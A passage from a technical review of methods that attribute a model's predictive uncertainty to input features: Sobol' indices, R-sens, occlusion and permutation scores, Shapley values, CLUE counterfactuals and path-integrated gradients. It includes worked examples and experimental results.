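Suppose a network has learned the form Y = X₁ + wX₁X₂, where the weight w has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. At the same input, the mean prediction is still 8 but now has an epistemic standard deviation of 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. In general, the epistemic variance is 0.25X₁²X₂². The two features affect this variance equally, although their Shapley shares for the mean prediction are 3/4 and 1/4.

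Applying the same formulas to the epistemic variance itself gives each feature the same values, as expected from symmetry, with a first-order index of 1/4, a total index of 3/4 and a Shapley share of 1/2. Like the average slope, these values explain why the uncertainty differs between inputs, but not its level.

Another option is to treat the unknown weight as one more input. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2026), in *Information fusion and machine learning for sensitivity analysis*, describe earlier engineering studies that use auxiliary variables in this way, so that epistemic and aleatoric sources are ranked together. In the example, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 2.25, and w has a total index of 0.25/2.25, or 1/9. An engineer could use this index to decide whether more data would be worth the cost. But the index is for the weight, so it does not identify the features for which the missing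 knowledge matters.

### Error bars on the sensitivities

An uncertain model also makes the Sobol' indices uncertain. In the same example, each value of w gives a different function, and the total index of X₂ is w²/(1 + w²). This is 0.20 if w is 0.5, 0.50 if w is 1, and 0.69 if w is 1.5. Computing the index for many values of w drawn from the posterior gives an error bar for the index. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye call this kind of uncertainty "explanation uncertainty".

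Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2021) put such error bars on the sensitivities of neural networks. In their main example, the models predict the porosity of a 3D-printed plastic part from the temperature and speed of the nozzle. Only 39 experiments were available, so they also used knowledge of the physics. They penalized impossible predictions, such as negative porosity, during training, and they trained some models on 1,310 simulated parts before fitting them to the experiments.

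They compared small neural networks with Gaussian processes, which treat the unknown function's values as jointly normal and become less certain further from the data. For each network, they ran Monte Carlo dropout 100 times and computed the indices for every run. With all 39 experiments, the Gaussian processes gave first-order indices of about 0.65 for nozzle speed and 0.25 for temperature, with little interaction between the two. The networks gave broadly similar values.

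Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan count the networks' narrower error bars as an advantage. But the 95% intervals for temperature, from the models without added physics, suggest that the networks were overconfident:

| Experiments used | Gaussian process | Network with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00–0.37 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 10 | 0.08–0.25 | 0.22–0.23 |
| 20 | 0.13–0.34 | 0.17–0.18 |
| 30 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.23–0.25 |
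| 39 | 0.19–0.33 | 0.30–0.32 |

If the intervals covered the uncertainty due to scarce data, estimates made with more data should usually fall inside the earlier intervals. Each of the Gaussian process's intervals overlaps the next, but none of the network's do. Training the network first on parts simulated from physics did not fix this, although with five experiments it reduced the typical prediction error from 0.027 to 0.014. This network's interval for the temperature index was 0.78 to 0.81 with five experiments and 0.25 to 0.27 with all 39.

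The other example predicts a lake's temperature from 11 variables. The basic network's interval for the sensitivity to the day of the year was 0.08–0.12 with 500 observations, 0.45–0.49 with 750 and 0.16–0.19 with 1,000. The Gaussian process also failed once, when its interval moved from 0.61–0.77 with 750 observations to 0.24–0.53 with 1,000. In the printing example, the networks often predicted better than the Gaussian processes, so accurate predictions do not guarantee reliable error bars on the sensitivities.

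Engineers who need reliable error bars still tend to prefer other models to Bayesian neural networks. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, leave these networks out of their comparison because the networks' uncertainty estimates are often less reliable than those of Gaussian processes and of regressions on simple building-block functions. *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Aleatory Sensitivities Across Epistemic Space* (2026) uses a Bayesian polynomial model on a problem with known Sobol' indices. The model's 95% intervals contained the exact values, even though they were so narrow that the plots had to magnify them at least a thousandfold.

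### Comparing neighbouring predictive distributions

The gradient of the mean prediction does not show how uncertain the prediction is. Paananen and colleagues therefore use a Rényi divergence to compare the predictive distribution at an input x with the one at a neighbouring input. Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how different two distributions are, and the best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

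The divergence is zero if the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so it has its minimum at x, where its first derivative is always zero. If the mean rises by 1 per unit of the feature and the standard deviation stays at 1, moving the feature by δ gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of δ²/2. This is 0.005 for a step of 0.1 and 0.02 for a step of 0.2. The second derivative, which is 1 here, measures how sharply the divergence curves upwards from its minimum. The method, called R-sens, uses the square root of this second derivative as the feature's score.

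For a normal predictive distribution with mean μ(x) and standard deviation s(x), a small step δ in feature i gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{s^2}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

and the score is therefore

$$\text{R-sens}_i = \frac{1}{s}\sqrt{\left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

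The score combines the slope of the mean with the slope of the standard deviation and divides both by the standard deviation. A feature can get a high score by changing the prediction, the uncertainty, or both. In Watson and colleagues' example, where Y has mean X and standard deviation Z, the score of X is 1/Z and that of Z is √2/Z. X therefore gets 71 percent of Z's score, although it has no effect on the uncertainty.

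The term containing the slope of s equals twice the squared slope of the entropy, so a user could report it separately. But s covers the whole predictive distribution, including noise, so even this term does not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the two effects cannot be separated, because a single probability p determines both the prediction and its uncertainty. The score is |∂p/∂xᵢ| divided by √(p(1 − p)). If p is 0.5 and changes by 0.2 per unit of the feature, the score is 0.4, even though the entropy is at its maximum there and has a slope of zero.

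Paananen and colleagues used a linear regression to show how limited data affect the score. They drew ten observations in which the outcome depends on x₁ but not on x₂. The score of x₁ falls towards the edges of the data, where the prediction is less certain. The score of x₂ is above zero because the model's uncertainty changes with x₂. With unlimited data, both effects disappear, and each score becomes proportional to the size of the feature's coefficient.

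Their main experiment tested whether R-sens ranks features correctly by importance. In each of 500 repetitions, they simulated 200 observations of ten features whose effects had the same shape but different strengths, from 1 to 10. They used the true function as the mean prediction and added an artificial uncertainty that grew away from the centre of the data. For most shapes, R-sens ranked features about as well as the average absolute slope of the mean prediction did, and it ranked them better for functions that are steep in the tails.

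R-sens's advantage widened when they distorted the predictions far from the centre, where the model was also least certain. For linear effects, the average slope's ranking error was 2.6 points higher than R-sens's. This setup favours methods that give less weight to uncertain predictions, as R-sens does. The features also had many extreme values, and the gap shrank to 0.2 points when the features were normally distributed instead. On distorted cubic effects, a simpler method that measures how much the mean prediction varies beat R-sens by 4.4 points.

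The correct ranking in these tests ordered features by the strength of their effect on the outcome. The results therefore support R-sens as a measure of which features matter for the prediction, but do not show whether it finds the sources of uncertainty.

Paananen and colleagues also extended the method to pairs of features. With few observations, this version assigned more importance to nonexistent interactions than the second derivative of the mean did. On bicycle rental data, both methods identified interactions that improved predictions, and adding the three strongest was enough to match a model with all of them.

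R-sens needs a formula for the predictive distribution. Gaussian processes provide one, exactly or approximately, but the Bayesian neural networks of Depeweg and colleagues produce samples instead. Fitting a normal distribution to the samples would allow R-sens to be used, but it would lose much of what these networks can learn, such as the two separate curves in Depeweg's example.

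## Replacing one feature and measuring the change in uncertainty

To measure how much a feature's value as a whole contributes to a model's uncertainty, which a slope does not do, one can replace the value with others drawn at random and compare the uncertainty before and after. *Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Chai, 2018) used this approach to explain a network's uncertainty about single images. *Model-agnostic variable importance for predictive uncertainty* (Wood, Papamarkou and colleagues, 2023) used it to score features over a whole dataset, for any model that returns a predictive distribution. Chai averages the model's predictions over the replacements, while Wood and colleagues average the entropies of the predictions, so the two methods can give very different answers about the same feature.

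### Hiding a patch of an image

Chai, then a master's student at Cambridge, first applied the gradient method of Depeweg and colleagues to photographs. The method gave neighbouring pixels different scores, even though such pixels usually look alike, and it produced a separate map for each colour channel. Chai therefore switched to hiding whole squares of pixels.

The replacement squares come from a normal distribution fitted to patches of the training images. On small photographs, each square measured 8 by 8 pixels, and its distribution depended on the pixels around it within a 10-by-10 area. The replacements therefore match the border of the square but ignore the rest of the image. The score of square i is

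$$\Delta U_i(x) = U(x) - U(x_{-i})$$

where U is the total, aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and x₋ᵢ is the image without the square. A negative score means that seeing the square makes the network more certain.

Let p_{mk} be the class probabilities that the network computes with replacement m and weights k. With M replacements and K sets of weights, the uncertainty without the square is

$$U_{\text{total}}(x_{-i}) = H\Big[\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m,k} p_{mk}\Big], \qquad U_{\text{ale}}(x_{-i}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H\Big[\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{mk}\Big]$$

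The epistemic part is the difference between the two. The aleatoric part requires passing every replacement through the network with the same weights, so Chai kept the same units switched off for all of them. A pixel's final score is the average over all the squares that contain it.

Both formulas average the predictions and then take the entropy. Suppose a model predicts yes with probability 0.9 if a feature is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0, and both values are equally likely. The entropy is 0.47 bits in either case. Without the feature, the average prediction is 0.5 and the entropy is 1 bit, so Chai's score is −0.53 at both values. Averaging the entropies instead gives 0.47 bits without the feature as well, and so a score of zero. Averaging predictions measures how much the feature reveals about the outcome, whereas averaging entropies measures whether the feature's current value makes the model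 more or less certain than other values would.

Averaging predictions also affects the signs of the scores. The entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. If the replacements are realistic, a feature's total and aleatoric scores therefore can't be positive when averaged over its possible values. Its epistemic score can't be negative on average, because averaging over an unknown feature can hide disagreements between sets of weights.

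For example, suppose one member of an ensemble predicts yes with probability 1 if a feature is 1 and with probability 0 if it is 0, while a second member makes the opposite predictions. When the feature is known, the members disagree completely, and the uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it epistemic. When it is hidden, each member's average prediction is 0.5, so the members agree and the 1 bit of uncertainty is all aleatoric. Knowing the feature therefore adds 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, even if both of its values are common in the training data.

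### Photographs and skin lesions

Chai tested the method on CIFAR10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, using a dropout network that classified 71.5 percent of the test images correctly. On difficult images, the main object usually lowered aleatoric uncertainty, while the background raised epistemic uncertainty. In one photograph, grey water around a ship raised epistemic uncertainty. Chai suggests that such water was rare in the training images, since many ships in the dataset appear against blue. In another, the network misclassified a horse as a deer, and a fence raised epistemic uncertainty. On images that the network classified confidently, the object lowered both kinds of uncertainty.

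The formula tends to produce the signs seen on the difficult images, so they are weak evidence that the backgrounds were unfamiliar. Chai tested this explanation more directly by training networks with between 10 and 100 percent of the ship photographs and explaining each network's uncertainty about the same ship. With 10 percent, many parts of the image raised epistemic uncertainty. As Chai added ships, these increases faded, and some parts began to lower epistemic uncertainty. But aleatoric uncertainty fell too, although by definition more data should not reduce it.

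The skin-lesion network was trained on only 414 images for each of four diagnoses and reached an accuracy of 58.5 percent. The surrounding skin hardly affected its uncertainty, and the aleatoric and epistemic maps highlighted different parts of the lesion. Chai describes the evaluation as entirely qualitative, so it does not establish that the maps highlighted the right parts.

### Shuffling one feature across a dataset

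Permutation feature importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, shuffles one feature's values among the test cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. Wood and colleagues apply this to the predictive distribution q. Let x̃⁽ⁱ⁾ be test case i after feature j has received its value from another case. The two scores are

$$\text{Likelihood-PFI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log q(y^{(i)} \mid x^{(i)}) - \log q(y^{(i)} \mid \tilde{x}^{(i)})\big]$$

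$$\text{Entropy-PFI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H(q(y \mid \tilde{x}^{(i)})) - H(q(y \mid x^{(i)}))\big]$$

Likelihood-PFI measures how much less probability the model gives to the true outcomes after shuffling. Entropy-PFI measures how much less certain the model becomes, whether or not its predictions are correct. The sign is the opposite of Chai's, so a positive score means the feature's true values make the model more certain.

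Suppose two sensors always agree and each is on half the time. The model's entropy is 0.2 bits when they agree and 1 bit when they don't. If we shuffle one sensor's readings, the sensors disagree in half the cases. The average entropy rises from 0.2 to 0.6 bits, so the Entropy-PFI is 0.4 bits.

If a feature is independent of all the others, shuffling it produces cases just as typical as the originals, and Wood and colleagues prove that its Entropy-PFI is zero. In the example by Watson and colleagues, Z is the standard deviation of Y and is independent of X. Z is the only source of differences in uncertainty, but it scores zero because some values of Z make the model more certain and others less, and these effects cancel.

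Wood and colleagues therefore interpret the two scores together. If both are zero, the feature is probably uninformative. A positive Likelihood-PFI with an Entropy-PFI of zero indicates that the feature provides information no other feature does. A high Entropy-PFI indicates that the feature shares information with others, so Likelihood-PFI probably understates its value.

For a closer look at a feature, Wood and colleagues plot the average entropy when it has the same value v in every test case:

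$$\text{Entropy-PDP}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(q(y \mid x_{-j}^{(i)},\, x_j = v)\big)$$

This is a partial dependence plot for entropy (Entropy-PDP). The curves for individual cases are called individual conditional expectation curves (Entropy-ICE). Matching versions plot the negative log-likelihood instead. In Watson and colleagues' example, the Entropy-PDP of Z rises with Z, which shows the effect that Entropy-PFI misses.

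### Results on artificial and real data

The first experiment has ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The probability of the outcome is 0.9 if the first four features add up to more than 2, and 0.1 otherwise. Wood and colleagues trained a random forest on 3,750 cases and computed the scores on another 1,250. When they replaced the tenth feature with a copy of the first, the Likelihood-PFI of the first feature fell, and the first feature and its copy had the highest Entropy-PFI. When they copied an irrelevant feature instead, the Entropy-PFI of that feature and its copy rose only slightly.

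Under the true rule, the outcome's entropy is 0.47 bits for every input, so a model that had learned the rule exactly would have an Entropy-PFI of zero for every feature. The scores therefore reflect the forest's errors in learning the rule, not noise in the outcome.

In the second experiment, a Gaussian process learned a sum of five terms from 500 cases:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.9X_3^2 + X_4 + X_5 + \varepsilon$$

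The first two features had a correlation of 0.8, as did the third and fourth, while the fifth was independent. The fifth was important for the likelihood, but its Entropy-PFI was almost zero. The other scores were also small. The highest was about 0.012 nats, which corresponds to a 1.2 percent larger predictive standard deviation.

When Wood and colleagues cut the noise variance from 2 to 0.5, the highest Entropy-PFI rose to about 0.035. They conclude that aleatoric uncertainty also affects the score. Aleatoric uncertainty can do so even if it is constant. For example, if shuffling raises the epistemic variance from 0.05 to 0.10, the entropy rises by 0.012 nats when the noise variance is 2, but by 0.044 nats when it is 0.5.

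In a comparison of a Gaussian process and a dropout network on real data about concrete strength, the concrete's age had the highest Likelihood-PFI in both models (about 7 and 0.5 nats respectively) but very little Entropy-PFI. As a check, random forests were trained to predict each feature from the others, and they could predict every feature except age. Despite age's low Entropy-PFI, the entropy varied with age in the individual curves.

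On diabetes data, blood glucose had the highest Likelihood-PFI in both a random forest and a Bayesian neural network. Average entropy, plotted against glucose, peaked at a glucose value of about 150. Between 100 and 170, patients with and without diabetes are both common, so glucose gives little information about the diagnosis there. This plot comes closer than either permutation score to explaining why the models are uncertain.

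*Uncertainty-Aware Feature Importance in Deep-Drawing Using Entropy-PFI on Production Data* (2026) applies the method to manufacturing data from more than 46,000 cycles of a process that presses sheet metal into shape, using a Gaussian process with 19 features. Entropy-PFI represented the features' contributions to uncertainty more faithfully than ordinary permutation importance or SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values. But permutation importance usually explains a model's errors and SHAP its predictions, so this result does not show how Entropy-PFI compares with other methods of attributing uncertainty.

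### Unfamiliar combinations of features

Shuffling a feature's values can create cases that never occur, such as a tall person with the weight of a baby. The usual objection is that the importance scores then depend on how the model behaves far from its training data (*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, 2019). Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues call unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and propose conditional and restricted alternatives (*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, 2026).

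Wood and colleagues answer that a model should become less certain about unfamiliar combinations, and that Entropy-PFI measures this loss of certainty. They also show that the conditional remedy, which draws replacement values from the feature's distribution given the other features, fails for their score. The new cases follow the same distribution as the old ones, so their average entropy is the same and every feature scores zero.

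But that proof depends on averaging entropies. Chai also draws replacements conditionally, but averages the predictions before computing entropy. The scores can then be nonzero because they still reflect what the feature reveals about the outcome. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the conditional score is −0.53 bits if the feature is independent of the others. So a feature's effect on entropy can be measured without unfamiliar inputs, although Entropy-PFI depends on them.

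The reply also depends on the model becoming less certain when an input is unfamiliar. In one-dimensional tests, *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) found that Gaussian processes and a Bayesian neural network became less certain away from the training data, while the variance of a dropout network stayed roughly constant. For a dropout network like the one Wood and colleagues used on the concrete data, a low Entropy-PFI may mean either that the feature is unrelated to the others or that the network's uncertainty doesn't rise when their relationship is broken.

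*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty was clearly the best signal of unfamiliar inputs in ensembles of neural networks, but not always in ensembles of boosted trees. This is probably because unfamiliar inputs end up in tree branches with a mixture of classes, which raises the aleatoric estimate. Entropy-PFI may still detect the change, but the increase in uncertainty need not be epistemic. Wood and colleagues advise against using the score to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty and say that users need to know how their model extrapolates.

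Entropy-PFI can be negative without any extrapolation. Suppose two medical tests are each positive half the time but contradict each other in 90 percent of patients. If the tests agree, the diagnosis is certain, and if they disagree, two diagnoses are equally likely. The average entropy is therefore 0.9 bits. Shuffling one test's results across patients makes the tests agree half the time, which lowers the average entropy to 0.5 bits and gives an Entropy-PFI of −0.4 bits. All four combinations of results occur in real patients, and the model may be perfectly accurate.

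Wood and colleagues are more cautious about extrapolation in the partial dependence plots. In one test, all the training points lay near the edge of a square. The Entropy-PDP peaked in the middle of each feature's range, but no real test case had an entropy as high as that peak. The individual curves showed that the entropy was high only when both features were near the middle of their ranges, where there were no training points.

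### When one feature can stand in for another

Both methods replace one feature, or one patch, at a time. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) criticized the earlier prediction-explanation method that Chai later extended. In their example, 1 OR 1, hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so the method treats both values as irrelevant.

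The same happens with uncertainty. Let X and Z be independent fair coins, coded as 0 or 1, and let Y = X OR Z. If both are 1, hiding either one leaves Y certain, and Chai's method gives both a score of zero. Hiding both leaves Y = 1 with a probability of 3/4, and the entropy rises to 0.81 bits. A Shapley value whose payoff is the entropy given the known features averages over the two orders in which they can become known. Whichever feature comes first lowers the entropy by 0.81 bits and the second by nothing, so each gets −0.41. At other inputs, the scores in bits are:

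| X, Z | X, hidden alone | Z, hidden alone | X, Shapley value | Z, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.41 | −0.41 |

Replacing one feature at a time gives the coins too little credit when both are 1 and too much when both are 0. In the second case, the scores add up to −2, although the entropy falls by only 0.81 bits. The Shapley values add up to −0.81 in every row, apart from rounding.

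Entropy-PFI is zero for both features because Y is certain for every complete pair of values. Shapley values would also be zero if their payoff averaged these entropies, since every payoff would be zero. Koenen and colleagues still average them in their Shapley method, because the entropy given only some of the features depends on distributions that are usually too hard to compute.

Chai gives the example of a photograph with two cars, where hiding one leaves the other visible. Hiding both requires finding the right combination of patches, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of patches.

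## Counterfactuals and pixel maps for Bayesian deep networks

With gradients, an algorithm can adjust every pixel at once instead of searching for the right combination of patches. CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), by Antorán and colleagues, uses them to look for an input that resembles the original but about which the network is more certain. The differences between the two inputs are the explanation. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, start from a similar input to divide the uncertainty among the pixels. Wang and colleagues divide it without a second input. All three methods require differentiating the model, as does the gradient method of Depeweg and colleagues.

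### How CLUE finds a more certain input

Changing the pixels directly along the gradient tends to produce noise, so CLUE searches using a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learns what realistic inputs look like. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its latent code z, and the decoder μ turns a code back into an input. For handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the code has 20 numbers.

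Given an original input x₀, CLUE looks for the code that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\big(\mu(z)\big) + \lambda_x\,\lVert \mu(z) - x_0\rVert_1 + \lambda_y\, d_y\big(f(\mu(z)), f(x_0)\big)$$

The first term is the network's uncertainty about the decoded input, which can be an entropy or a standard deviation. The second sums the absolute changes in the features, which encourages the search to leave most of them unchanged. The third penalizes changes in the prediction f. Antorán and colleagues set λ_y to zero in their main experiments, so the new input may belong to a different class.

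The search has four steps:

1. Encode x₀ and use the result as the first value of z.
2. Decode z, run the result through the network and compute the objective.
3. Differentiate the objective through both the network and the decoder, and adjust z to lower it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between three and 35 times, then decode the final code.

The weight λ_x influences which features appear in the explanation. Suppose a network's entropy for a loan application is 0.9 bits. One altered application lowers the entropy to 0.3 with changes that add up to 1, and another lowers it to 0.1 with changes that add up to 4. The better one has the lower score, which is its entropy plus λ_x times its total change. If λ_x is 0.1, the scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the first is better. If λ_x is 0.02, they are 0.32 and 0.18, so the second is better. Antorán and colleagues chose λ_x for each dataset so that uncertainty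 and distance had similar magnitudes, which is a reasonable convention but not the only one.

For tabular data, CLUE converts each change into percentiles of the training data. It highlights numerical features that moved by at least 15 percentile points and all categories that changed. For images, it squares the change in each pixel and keeps the sign, so changes of 0.8 and 0.2 become scores of 0.64 and 0.04. On a white-on-black digit, the sign shows whether adding ink (positive) or removing it (negative) would make the network more certain, so CLUE can identify a missing stroke.

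### Many ways to become certain

One example in the paper uses COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants in the United States. The network's prediction was uncertain about whether a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction would reoffend. One counterfactual reduced the charge to a misdemeanour and removed the conviction. Another, from a slightly different starting code, instead changed her sex to male and her age to between 25 and 45. Both made the prediction certain, although they changed entirely different features.

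A counterfactual shows one way to change the input so that the prediction becomes certain, and the size of the change to a feature doesn't measure that feature's share of the uncertainty. A user who saw only the first counterfactual would wrongly conclude that age and sex had nothing to do with the uncertainty.

*Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) extends CLUE to return several explanations. Its first extension, also published as the workshop paper *δ-CLUE* (2021), starts from many random codes and keeps every search within a distance δ of the original code. If a step goes beyond δ, the algorithm moves the code back to that distance. For an ambiguous digit, some searches might end at a clear 7 and others at a clear 9. A larger δ leads to inputs that the model is more certain about but that resemble the original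 less.

Many of these searches end at nearly the same input. A second extension, ∇-CLUE, therefore optimizes a set of k counterfactuals together and rewards their diversity D:

$$\mathcal{L}(z_1,\dots,z_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathcal{L}(z_i) - \lambda_D\, D(z_1,\dots,z_k)$$

Ley and colleagues optimized a measure of diversity that equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)² for two counterfactuals a distance d apart. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if d is 1. On digits and credit data, a larger λ_D also made sets of ten counterfactuals more diverse by almost every other measure, and the average uncertainty rose only a little.

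The third extension, GLAM-CLUE, learns a single shift in the latent code for a whole group, such as all the 4s that the network is uncertain about. It is trained to keep the shift small while bringing the decoded digits close to 4s that the network is certain about. Training took 17.6 seconds on average, and each explanation then took 0.024 seconds, compared with 4.68 for CLUE. The network classified 98 percent of the shifted digits as 4s, against 87 percent of the digits from CLUE.

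Training on counterfactuals that CLUE had already found gave the best shifts, but running CLUE first adds to the preparation time. GLAM-CLUE also applies the same shift to every uncertain 4, so it shows what these digits have in common but can miss what is odd about a particular one.

### Comparison with gradients and a user study

The true uncertainty of an altered input is unknown in a real dataset, so Antorán and colleagues trained a separate generative model on each of five datasets and treated it as the true source of the data. They drew artificial data from it, trained a Bayesian neural network on them, and used the generative model to compute the actual noise at each counterfactual. A counterfactual that only exploits a weakness of the network does not reduce this noise. For epistemic uncertainty, they measured how much the network's prediction error fell.

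CLUE was compared with two other methods. The first takes a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty, and is a local version of Depeweg and colleagues' sensitivity analysis. The second, U-FIDO, chooses features to mask and fills them in with their expected values given the other features. The score combines the uncertainty removed with the distance from the original input, and ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

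On handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.26 for epistemic and 0.27 for aleatoric uncertainty, against 0.66 and 0.68 for the gradient step. Across all five datasets and both kinds of uncertainty, CLUE beat the gradient step seven times, tied once and lost twice. Both losses were for aleatoric uncertainty on datasets with few features. U-FIDO did better against CLUE than the gradient step did, winning four times, losing five times and tying once.

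In tests on real data, the gradient step moved inputs further from real examples than CLUE did. On digits, it lowered the entropy about as much as CLUE (0.60 against 0.63), but its images were further from the nearest training image (6.9 against 4.4). On COMPAS, it lowered the entropy by 0.265 but ended up at a distance of 8 from the nearest real case. CLUE stayed within 0.07 of a real case on average, but lowered the entropy by only 0.014.

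In the main user study, each question showed one case about which the network was uncertain and one about which it was certain. Participants then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The four versions of the survey differed only in where the certain example came from. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version, which had 18 questions about COMPAS and a dataset on law students. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

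| Source of the certain example | All questions | Network was certain | Network was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82 | 71 | 96 |
| Chosen by a person | 62 | 38 | 93 |
| Chosen at random | 62 | 31 | 100 |
| Gradient step | 53 | 21 | 93 |

The percentages imply that the network was certain about ten of the 18 test cases. Someone who answered "certain" every time would have scored 56 percent, more than the group with gradient steps did. Almost everyone recognized the uncertain cases, probably because earlier volunteers had matched each test case with a similar uncertain example. CLUE's advantage came from the certain cases. Its examples evidently help people predict when a network will be certain, but participants did not have to identify what had caused the uncertainty.

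In a smaller study with digits, the cause of the network's uncertainty was known. Antorán and colleagues removed 520 sevens from the training data, choosing those with a dash through the stem and their closest lookalikes, and did the same for fours with a closed top. This made the network uncertain about such digits. Five students saw examples labelled certain or uncertain, then predicted the network's uncertainty about new digits correctly 67 percent of the time. Another five, who also saw counterfactuals from CLUE, were right 88 percent of the time. Besides being small, the study had no group that saw a different kind of explanation, so part of the gain might come from seeing any clear digit next to an unclear one.

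### The influence of the generator

CLUE can produce only inputs that its decoder can generate. A weak autoencoder smooths away unusual details, so encoding and decoding a digit can be enough to make the network more certain. Suppose the entropy is 1.2 bits for the original, 0.5 for its reconstruction and 0.2 for the final counterfactual. The autoencoder's errors then account for 0.7 bits of the total reduction of 1.0 bits, but the map of differences doesn't separate these errors from the changes found by the search.

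Antorán and colleagues found that larger autoencoders preserved more of the uncertainty than small ones, and the counterfactuals then needed fewer changes. Ley and colleagues found that autoencoders with shorter codes gave more diverse explanations, which they attributed to poor reconstruction. A simple check is to compute the reconstruction's uncertainty before starting the search.

A large autoencoder can still be biased by its training data. If a loan dataset contains few applicants over 80, the decoder may not be able to produce a realistic one, and the counterfactuals will tend to make such applicants younger whether or not age caused the uncertainty.

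### Integrating along a path from a confident image

The difference between two images shows how much each pixel changed, but not how much that change affected the uncertainty. Perez and colleagues measure the effect by following a path γ from a reference image x⁰ to the original image x. The score of pixel i is

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial H(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha, \qquad \gamma(0) = x^0,\quad \gamma(1) = x$$

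At each small step along the path, a pixel's contribution is its change in brightness multiplied by the slope of the entropy with respect to that pixel. By the chain rule, the pixels' contributions add up to the change in entropy during that step. Over the whole path, the scores therefore add up to H(x) − H(x⁰).

Unlike a slope, the integral therefore explains the level of the uncertainty. In the artificial function from Depeweg and colleagues, x₂ has a slope of zero at x₂ = 0, but integrating along the path from x₂ = 3 to x₂ = 0 gives it a score of 2.79, which is the entire increase in the noise between those points.

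Integrated gradients, the standard version of the method, follows a straight line from a black or white reference image to the original. If the reference is black, the black pixels of the original don't change and get no score, even if the network is uncertain because ink is missing there. The images along the line don't look like the training data, and the network may also be uncertain about the reference.

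Perez and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder to find a reference that resembles x, belongs to the class the network predicted for x, and has an entropy close to zero. The search also penalizes latent codes far from those of typical images. A second search finds the code that best reconstructs x, without requiring certainty. The path from the reference to x first follows a straight line between the two codes, with each step decoded into an image. It then follows a short straight line from the reconstruction to x, which corrects the autoencoder's errors.

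Since the entropy of the reference is almost zero, the scores add up to nearly all of the uncertainty about x. The same path works for the aleatoric and epistemic parts, which are both close to zero at the reference because neither can exceed the total. A pixel's epistemic score is its total score minus its aleatoric score. A pixel with a negative score makes the network more certain than the corresponding pixel of the reference would.

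### Blurring the pixels with the highest scores

To test the scores, Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels in order, from the highest score down, and recorded the largest fall in entropy along the way. They used handwritten digits, small pictures of clothes, and photographs of faces in which a network looked for smiles, arched eyebrows or bags under the eyes. The table shows the reduction in entropy, in percent, after blurring up to 5 percent of the pixels:

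| Path | Digits | Clothes | Smiles | Eyebrows | Eye bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, from a plain image | 51 | 20 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Straight, from black and white images | 63 | 22 | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| Straight, from a confident image | 87 | 43 | 18 | 21 | 15 |
| Decoded, from a confident image | 87 | 39 | 32 | 24 | 17 |

On digits and clothes, the improvement came from the confident reference, and the decoded path added nothing. On faces, the decoded path helped, but the gain was large only for smiles. CLUE's pixel differences did much worse than the decoded path on all five tasks.

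The results depend on the strength of the blur. Very strong blurring produces unfamiliar images, and the reductions shrink for every method. Blurring also cannot add a missing stroke, so finding one does little to improve a method's score on this test.

The autoencoder matters less here than it does for CLUE, as long as it is large enough. Blurring the top 1 percent of pixels reduced the entropy of digits by 47 percent with latent codes of 4 numbers, 74 percent with 32 and 76 percent with 259.

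The choice of starting point matters more. Suppose a network gives an ambiguous digit a probability of 0.51 of being a 4 and 0.49 of being a 9. The starting point is then a clear 4 with an open top, and any ink that partly closes the top gets a positive score. If the two probabilities were swapped, the starting point would be a clear 9, and the remaining gap would get the positive score, even though the entropy would be the same.

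Even with fixed endpoints, the result depends on the path between them. For the function x₁x₂ from Sarpong and Commey's example, a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives each feature ½. But if x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes, the function stays at zero until x₂ rises, so x₂ gets the whole score.

### Passing uncertainty back through the network

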